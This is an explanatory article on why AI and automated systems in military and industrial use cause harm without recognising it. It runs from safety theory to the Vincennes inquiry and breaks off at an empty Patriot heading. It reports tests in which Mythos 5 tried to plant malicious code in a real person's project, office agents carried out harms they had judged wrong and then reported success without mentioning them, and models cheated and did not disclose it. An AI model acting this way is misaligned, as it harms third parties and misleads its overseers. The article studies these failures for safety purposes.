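# Failure modes of AI systems deployed in high-stakes military and industrial settings

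## What it means for a system to cause harm without recognising it

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps armed forces find targets, steers mining trucks, monitors factory machines and changes settings in the software behind essential services. Some of its outputs are wrong, and an error in this work can kill someone or cut off a town's power. Often the system raises no alarm when this happens, reports its usual confidence and moves on to the next task. A harm is unrecognised when it follows from an output that the system does not treat as an error or a danger. Recognition here describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. A system recognises a harm when the prospect of it changes what the system does, for instance by making it stop or ask a person.

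The systems discussed here are used in defence, manufacturing, mining, transport and infrastructure. In a strategy quoted in MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), the US Department of Defense describes AI broadly as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Many of these systems are decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend an action for a person to approve. An agent carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

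This section also covers older, rule-based machinery. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do, which does not require the device to learn. An autopilot with fixed rules is useful evidence because its supervisors, like those of AI, had to watch a machine that was nearly always right and whose mistakes looked much like its correct outputs. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described over-reliance on automation as a form of misuse that leads to failures of monitoring. However, an engineer can read a fixed rule and reproduce the failure, which is seldom possible with a trained neural network, so the older cases are more useful for understanding the supervisors than the machines.

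### Three ways a harm can go unrecognised

A system may cause harm that nothing in its computations represents. Suppose a mine's software picks the shortest truck routes and has no variable for a surveyor on foot. If the shortest route runs through the surveyor's position, the software still rates it best. This is unrepresented harm, and it has occurred in driverless cars. According to MITRE, the programming of Uber's test car covered pedestrians in or near a crosswalk but not jaywalkers.

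A harm can also be unrepresented when all the relevant facts have reached the system and it never puts them together. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office tasks of this sort for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C. Another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant, with advice to avoid water above 38 °C. If I is the instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the screens the agent sees, every task satisfies

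harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

A safety filter that inspects the instruction and then each screen separately will pass all of them. The model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running without written reasoning, went through with the harmful action in 78% of tasks, and in 98.8% of those runs its text never mentioned the fact about the person at risk. (Silence in the text does not prove that nothing inside the network encoded the danger.)

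Other cases involve misjudged harm, in which the system has a suitable category for the harm but gets the facts wrong. Targeting software might be set to exclude all clinics and still propose one as a target because its database records the building as a barracks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, lists both problems among the reasons a robot's safety checks fail: the specification may be incomplete, or the robot's estimate of its surroundings may be out of date.

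One example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often wrongly stated that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human using such an assistant would leave the same file.

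Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had the facts wrong. They took the summary of the model's work from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was live. Then they either let the model resume the task with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation. When asked, after about four insertions, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 in place, it still attacked in every sample. It stopped in most runs only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25.

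Correcting the facts corrected the model's answers but did not change its behaviour. In this failure, called unheeded harm, the system can identify the harm when asked, but that ability does not govern what it does. Six of the seven models in the experiment showed this gap, though its apparent size depends somewhat on the question. Asking only whether the maintainer was real produced a clear gap in just three of them. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which may account for part of the improvement.

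Zhou and colleagues found the gap in much more ordinary work. They showed models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks. When they worked through the same tasks as agents, also with reasoning on, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to 81–89% of those they carried out. In many runs the agent wrote down the conflict, confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the conflict. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI took harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations kept the rate low partly by leaving much of the harmless work unfinished.

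The gap between a model's judgement and its actions does not seem to be a fixed property of language models. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had small open models choose an action in scenarios with some pressure to do wrong, and separately asked them which action was right. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had the gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same Llama weights, had no detectable gap. Because both models started from the same weights, the difference must come from later training. The models only chose from lettered options, which is very different from running a plant.

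The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A new sensor or variable can address unrepresented harm, and fresher data can address misjudged harm. Neither helps much with unheeded harm, because the system already has the information and something outside it has to block the action. Harms can also shift between categories. Switching on reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's harmful actions from 78% to 52%, but in most of the remaining harmful runs the model now stated the conflict before acting, which moved those harms from unrepresented to unheeded. All the evidence for unheeded harm comes from language models doing desk work or cybersecurity exercises. An ordinary image classifier cannot answer questions about its own actions, so the main concerns for such systems are unrepresented and misjudged harm.

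### Error cost and detectability

The damage an AI system's mistake does depends on how severe it is, whether anyone can undo it and how often the mistake repeats. A sorting machine that throws away one good part wastes very little money, but if it throws away every good part for a month, the plant may have to close. Repetition can also hide harm. MITRE points out that when a system operates at scale, the pattern may show only across many cases, which people looking at one case at a time are unlikely to connect.

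Detectability, the chance that a person or another system notices an error in time to prevent or limit the harm, matters as much as accuracy. If p is the chance of an error, d its detectability and c the harm it does when undetected, the expected harm per output is very roughly p × (1 − d) × c. Suppose one system errs once in 100 outputs and its supervisors catch 99% of the errors, while another errs once in 1,000 outputs and its supervisors catch 10%. The supervisors miss one error per 10,000 outputs from the first system and nine from the second. If each missed error does the same harm, the more accurate system does nine times as much harm.

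The harm from an error depends partly on when someone detects it, which the formula ignores by treating every detected error as harmless. Someone who notices the error before the system acts can prevent the harm. Noticing during the action allows them to limit it, and noticing afterwards allows only repair and a chance to stop the next occurrence. The danger can also arise at different times. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for household robots, 67% of the unsafe tasks involve hazards during the action, 19% involve hazards that appear only after it, and 14% involve both. Those shares reflect how the designers built the test and don't measure how often real accidents happen, but they show why a supervisor who checks only that the job got done will miss some of the danger.

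Even specialists often detect incidents late. AISI contained the July 2026 incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but that hour excludes the time the agents had already been active. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for similar episodes and reported three. In August it found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth episode, from January. Supervisors also cannot rely on the system to tell them. AISI tested models for cheating, which it defined as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it when asked.

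### Four functions, and a camera that guards a press

How serious an error is and how easy it is to detect both depend on which part of a job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each one to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They judge a design mainly by its effect on the performance of the people involved, because automation changes human work as well as replacing it.

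In a hypothetical factory, a camera is mounted above a hydraulic press that stamps steel panels. Before each stroke, software examines the image and should hold the press if a hand is between the plates. A maintenance worker on the far side, out of the operator's sight, reaches in to clear scrap.

The first stage is gathering information. Oil mist has smeared the camera lens, so the worker's grey glove appears as a blur. The blur has caused no harm so far. Anyone who glanced at the image would notice the smear, and a simple routine that compared each morning's image with a clean one would detect it. Either check could be done at any time during the shift.

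The software labels the blur a rag and reports 98% confidence that the space is clear. Nobody is hurt yet, but the mistake has become harder to spot. To catch it, a person would have to see the image and the label together in the moment before the stroke, and few plants would pay someone to do that thousands of times a day. The opposite mistake, taking a rag for a hand, is easy to notice because it stops the press and annoys the operator.

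The software then chooses an action. A rule permits the press stroke whenever confidence is above 95%, and the software applies the rule correctly to a wrong confidence figure. The worker's hand is now at risk, although the decision is still reversible. If the software only lights a green lamp and the operator has to push a button, the operator can look first. If the rule triggers the press directly, only the worker is in a position to notice the error, with perhaps half a second to do so.

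Then the press carries out the action and permanently injures the worker. Everyone in the hall notices, but too late to prevent the injury, though cleaning the lens might protect the next worker. This function can also fail on its own, as when the software correctly orders a stop but a worn brake lets the plate keep moving. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* advises keeping an emergency stop that is independent of the rest of the system. The press needed one because every automatic step after the camera relied on the same bad picture.

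In this invented case, the harm increases from none to a maimed hand as the time available to notice the error shrinks from a work shift to half a second. Real systems need not follow that pattern. A wrong label that spreads to a thousand other machines could easily do more damage than one wrong movement.

### Terms for errors, confidence and trust

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, as when the press stops for a rag. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there, as when the press comes down with a hand in the way.

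The base rate is how often the thing being looked for occurs among the cases examined. Suppose the press makes 10,000 strokes a shift, with a hand in danger on one of them, and the software catches 98% of hands but wrongly stops 0.1% of clear strokes. That produces about ten false stops for each real one, and operators will learn that an alarm is usually false. A camera that never stopped the press would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety when the danger is rare.

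Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the strokes that well-calibrated software rates as 98% likely to be clear, about 98 in 100 are clear. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. If the developers trained the software on bare hands and yellow gloves and the plant then buys grey gloves, the software's accuracy and calibration may fail without any change to the code.

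Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as when an operator sees a green lamp and pushes the button without leaning over to look. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with older automated aids, Skitka distinguishes two forms. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without verifying it, or even though their other instruments contradict it.

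In one experiment, 80 students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events. Those with the aid had been told that it could fail but that their gauges never would. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 81% when the true figure was 94%. The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

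## Theory: why a system may give no sign of its own errors

In the flying experiment, students who relied on an aid missed many of the events it failed to announce. Such reliance is more dangerous the more often a system gives no warning when something is wrong. Work in fields as different as statistics and sociology offers theoretical reasons to expect this in some situations, but each reason depends on assumptions that a given factory or headquarters may not meet.

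### Training penalises only what someone measures

Developers train most AI systems by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. They collect n examples, x₁ to xₙ, with the right answers y₁ to yₙ, and choose a function ℓ that scores each output against the right answer. A training program then adjusts the system's internal parameters θ in small steps to reduce the average

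L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)].

Each training step follows the slope of L. A harm that doesn't change ℓ doesn't change the slope either, so training pushes the system neither towards the harm nor away from it. If two versions of the system have the same loss and one of them injures people, training can produce either one.

A loss can also treat very different errors as equal. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the right answer. If targeting software assigns the right answer a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, whether it mistook a barracks for a clinic or a clinic for a barracks. The first error may spare a legitimate target, while the second may kill patients. Developers can give the second error more weight, but only if someone anticipates it and decides how much weight to give it.

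Once in use, a system usually cannot compute even its training loss, because that requires the right answer, which people don't have when they use the system. It computes an output and perhaps a confidence score, so any sign of error has to come from outside. If a furnace controller sets the wrong fuel flow, a thermometer shows the wrong temperature a minute later. But software that mislabels a house as a weapons store may never receive a correction, especially if bombing destroys the evidence of what the house contained.

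The argument shows only that training doesn't have to produce a signal for a harm. Training still could, because a network may pick up features that correlate with harm, and language models learn a great deal about harm from text. That is probably why the office agents described earlier could identify most of the harms they went on to commit.

Organisations can also fail to see a system's errors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) points out that in systems engineering, safety means the absence of harm while a system pursues its purpose, and whether it achieves that purpose is a separate matter. Acceptance tests often measure only whether a system achieves its purpose. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, notes that software failure is typically defined as code not meeting its requirements. By that definition, software can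 work flawlessly throughout an accident. The US Navy's report described the systems on the USS John McCain that way after the warship hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing 10 sailors. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

### Confidence far from the training data

When nothing outside a system corrects its errors, its supervisors have to rely on its confidence scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these scores can come arbitrarily close to 100% in a very common kind of neural network, even on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

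These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Almost everything else in them is multiplication and addition. As a result, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the score of class k is a linear function of the input,

fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ,

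where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ are fixed for that region.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot come back to it, and because there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in one region for good. There the lead of the top class k over a rival j is

fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ),

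which grows without limit as α grows. The network turns scores into confidence with the softmax function, which for two classes is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)). A lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The further the input travels, the closer the confidence comes to 100%.

The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which should almost always hold in a normally trained network. The more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to cameras. It applies better to raw sensor readings, such as those from a pressure sensor when a fault sends the value far off the scale. To test images, Hein and colleagues scaled random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. On four ordinary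 networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. They built these images to produce high confidence, so the figure is weak evidence of how overconfident classifiers are in the field.

Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate it, does not remove the effect, because confidence still approaches 100% farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. On photographs from a related collection of other objects, it stayed at 76.4%. The method worked on images very different from the training photographs but hardly helped with similar ones, which are probably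 the more common problem on a production line.

The effect comes from the design of the network and is not inherent in classification. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, and far from all of them it gives every class nearly the same confidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that a ReLU network also improves if each weight in its last layer has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Far from the training data, the top class's lead and the uncertainty about that lead both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stays below 100%. The proof covers two classes, and experiments with more classes gave similar results. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*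 (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) acknowledged that the confidence can still level off too high, and added a term that makes the uncertainty grow faster than the lead.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector could flag strange inputs before anyone relied on the classifier's confidence. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and many of their detectors reuse the classifier. Some flag an input when the classifier's confidence is low. Others flag an input when its features, the internal numbers from which the classifier computes its scores, are far from those of the training examples.

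Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither low confidence nor distant features measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier cannot choose among the classes it has. Distant features mean that the input is unusual in the features the classifier uses to tell those classes apart. An input from outside the training distribution can still produce high confidence and ordinary features.

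A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the features it computed for the two overlapped almost completely. A detector based on those features scored 0.537 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. In a larger test of 14 image models, detectors based on confidence and related scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Confidence-based detectors also reject some familiar images, because a photograph with two familiar objects in it has two right answers and so tends to get low confidence.

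Li and colleagues also tested the usual fixes. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put anything else in an extra class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for that class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to what it had learned to recognise. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outliers improved most detection scores, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy images. A plant that used this method might detect unfamiliar objects better but classify familiar ones less accurately when conditions change. Methods that estimate uncertainty about a network's weights became less useful as training data increased, because more data reduces that uncertainty without adding information about new kinds of object.

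The critique is most convincing for unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors still score highly on a standard test built around CIFAR-10. Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.326 to 0.911.

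Mathematical results on whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs are also mixed. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no algorithm can learn to do this in several settings, though they add that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that an algorithm can learn it if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by some minimum distance, and not just distinct, although there may be no fixed limit on the data it needs. A developer cannot check whether such a gap exists for inputs that nobody has seen, and an enemy may try to close it, for example by disguising a missile launcher as a lorry.

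### Rare targets and false alarms

Most of a system's alarms can be false even when its inputs are familiar and its error rates are as advertised. Suppose software scans 1,000,000 satellite images, of which 100 show a missile launcher. It flags 95% of the images with launchers (its sensitivity) and 1% of the 999,900 without (its false-positive rate). This produces 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real, even though 99% of the software's outputs are correct.

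With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)].

When targets are this rare, the share of alarms that are real is close to s × b / f, where s is the sensitivity, b is the proportion of cases that are targets, and f is the false-positive rate. Halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles this share, while raising the sensitivity to 100% makes almost no difference. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

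The confidence that the software reports may hide the problem. Developers often train on collections in which targets are common, because they need enough examples of them. In a collection that is half launchers, 99% of this software's alarms would be right. If its developers calibrated it on that collection, it would report about 99% confidence for a typical alarm. In the field it would still report 99% when fewer than 1% of its alarms were right, although neither the code nor the appearance of launchers had changed.

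Someone who knows the base rate in the field can correct for this. If the odds of a launcher are 100 to 999,900 before an alarm, the alarm multiplies them by 95 (the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% false alarm rate), which gives about 1 to 105. But in a war, the number of launchers may be unknown. Testers face the same difficulty because, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), test cases for AI must reflect how often each kind of input occurs in use, which conventional software testing does not require.

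The example assumes a blind search, but many real searches aren't. If other intelligence narrows the field to 1,000 images that include all 100 launchers, the same software produces 95 real alarms and nine false ones. Checking every alarm with a second detector that has the same error rates would also help. In the wide search, it would cut the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100 and keep 90 of the real ones. This works only if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, which they may not be.

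### When to defer to a person

A system can avoid some errors by passing doubtful cases to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper by C. K. Chow, sets out the best rule for doing so. Let q be the probability that the system is right, E the cost of an error and D the cost of deferring, and let a correct action cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is (1 − q) × E and the cost of deferring is D, so acting is cheaper when (1 − q) × E < D. Rearranged, this is

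q > 1 − D/E.

Suppose an engineer's check of a command costs $50 and a wrong command does $500,000 of damage. The ratio is 1 to 10,000, so the system should act alone only if it is more than 99.99% likely to be right. The threshold is lower when waiting is dangerous. If a ship has seconds to respond to a missile, it could be lost while the system defers to the crew. If deferring does a tenth as much harm as a wrong action, the threshold is only 90%. The system doesn't need an exact probability because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with a threshold of 80% it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

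The confidence estimate does need to be on the correct side of the threshold. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually lack in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. That may help with moderate errors, but it does little for a ReLU network far from its training data, which may report 99.99% confidence in a wrong answer and so act alone when deferring matters most. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes deferring because a case is ambiguous from deferring because it is new. Chow's rule suits ambiguous cases, but new ones require a detector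 of unfamiliar inputs, which has the weaknesses that Li and colleagues describe.

The simple rule also assumes that the person is always right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a probability r that an error remains after review, and review is then worthwhile only if

q < 1 − r − D/E.

If the engineer who checks commands leaves an error in 2% of them, the threshold falls from 99.99% to 97.99%. At q = 98%, the average cost is $10,000 if the system acts alone and $10,050 if it requests a review. The system should therefore act alone, but only because a review is no better, and both options are far riskier than the original threshold suggested. The system's deferral rate does not reveal this risk because, as *READY or Not* (2026) argues, it does not measure what happens to the deferred cases.

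The costs are also hard to settle. Missing a launcher does a different kind of damage from bombing a lorry by mistake, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a single threshold cannot represent such a difference. When an error kills someone, choosing E is a moral and political decision. Khlaaf and West want democratic institutions to decide what risk is acceptable, and object that AI developers have in effect been deciding this themselves.

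### How much testing a low error rate requires

A threshold of 99.99% is of little use unless someone can confirm that the system meets it. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. To show an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

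Only outputs above the threshold count towards the 30,000, because the system will act alone only on those. The trials must also resemble real use, and testers must notice every error, which is hard when the system gives no sign of them. If testers notice only half the errors, 30,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 2 errors in 10,000 instead of 1.

Aircraft controls must meet far stricter limits. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but one failure is too few for a firm estimate.

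Testers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement, but for one program studied, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. Alternatively, three teams could write separate versions of a program and the system could use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. To confirm that the failures are independent, however, testers would have to measure those joint failures, which would take as long as the original test.

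The argument applies to software that handles many inputs a second. Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.3 years for a system that takes one input a day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Software that proposes a few maintenance orders or targets a day might be slow enough to test this way. But testers would still need an enormous number of realistic cases with known right answers, and getting them is likely to be the main obstacle.

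Others have looked for ways around the limit. Ashmore (2014) showed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but accepted that doing so is unlikely to be practical in all. Driverless cars would need extensive mileage, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes methods that give credit for earlier evidence. These positions are close to Littlewood's conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest. A factory that inspects parts all day could complete 30,000 trials in a few weeks, but nobody can run a test for 10 billion hours.

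### Accidents without a faulty part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, even with good parts and careful staff. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily follow. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next. *Machine Failing* explains that, under this theory, tight coupling calls for central control because small mishaps spread fast, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. An organisation cannot fully satisfy both demands. In 1979, US missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. *Machine Failing* attributes the alert to a hard-to-predict coincidence in which data from a training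 tape entered the system during a brief circuit failure at a ground station.

If Perrow is right, better confidence estimates would not prevent such accidents, because each component can be working within its specification and have no error to report.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations do manage hazardous technology safely, such as the US Navy, whose nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines have excellent safety records despite their intricate machinery. They credit habits such as deferring to expertise and studying failures. They also credit structures in which authority moves between the centre and the front line as the situation demands, which directly answers Perrow's dilemma. Both theories are hard to test. "Complex" and "tightly coupled" have no agreed scale, so a critic can call almost any accident normal afterwards, and a good record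 may be partly due to luck. The Navy's methods may also transfer poorly to AI, because an organisation learns from small failures only if it notices them, and a system that causes unrecognised harm gives it few to study.

*Machine Failing* criticises both theories for considering a system only once it is in service. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70–90% of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage. It also argues that the failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in 1991 was not a normal accident, because specialists already understood the fault and had written a fix. They had not expected crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

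In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must then take over in an emergency with skills that have faded from lack of use. Until then, the operator watches a process in which almost nothing happens, and people cannot keep up that kind of attention for long. If the designers chose the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator also has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them.

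Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pipe begins to leak and a controller opens the supply valve a little further each hour to keep the pressure steady. Every reading is accurate and the controller works as its designers intended, but the pressure looks normal until the valve is fully open. Then the pressure collapses, and the operator takes over a plant that has been leaking for hours.

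Her argument implies that r may rise as a system improves, because the system defers less often and the reviewer gets less practice. If r goes from 2% to 10% in the example of the $50 check, the threshold for acting alone falls from 97.99% to 89.99%, so the reviewer gets even fewer cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. She was writing about process plants and aircraft. Experiments are needed to find out how fast skills fade among people who supervise AI.

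Theory cannot establish how often any of this happens. Hein and colleagues proved that inputs with misplaced confidence exist, but not how often such inputs will reach a camera above a press. The launcher example depends on a base rate and the deferral rule on the reviewer's error rate, both of which have to be measured. Perrow's account is even vaguer, since an "unavoidable" accident could happen once a year or once a century.

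## Official investigations: automated air defence

Accident inquiries can establish the order in which things went wrong, sometimes to the second, but they cannot supply those rates. Air-defence systems suit these inquiries because some log radar data and operators' actions. Three inquiries, into accidents in 1988, 2003 and 2024, concern Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile battery. Both systems relied on rules that engineers wrote, not on trained networks.

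Each case involved Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A ship or battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The codes come in several modes, some purely military. The right reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will reply.

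### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed those minutes for the US military from the ship's data tapes.

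The radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles and tracked it accurately. The tapes show a steady climb inside the assigned air corridor and a transponder sending the code that the control tower had issued. Aegis did not classify the aircraft as a fighter. It was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that.

The crew's first mistake came about three minutes into the flight. An operator queried the aircraft with a separate IFF unit and got a single reply in a military mode, with a code the navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner had sent no such signal. The unit accepted replies only from a range that the operator had to adjust by hand, and it was still set to Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the reply, which unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried to the ship. The operator announced that the aircraft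 was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

The captain, Will Rogers, had meant to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. The altitudes Rogers received were correct until the range fell to about 15 miles. Then a sailor began reporting, and by the end was shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The sailor's screen would have shown it climbing, as would the console of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. That officer passed on the report without checking and later testified, "I reacted to people." Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

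Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide. The crew could have caught the false identification at any point in those four minutes by setting the IFF unit to the aircraft's range and querying again, and could have caught the altitude error by reading the altitude off a console.

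The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably made no difference, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had ignored repeated warnings and could still have attacked from that height. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe still wanted the navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens, which could not display altitude in real time.

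It is still uncertain why the sailor misread the altitude. Crist cited a medical team's idea of "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject data that does not fit. *Machine Failing* describes another possibility, in which Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and then gave 4474 to a US Navy plane landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would then have got accurate data on the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Or the crew may have mistaken the falling range for a falling altitude. The tapes can't settle this because they record what the consoles displayed, not what anyone read.

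### Patriot, 2003

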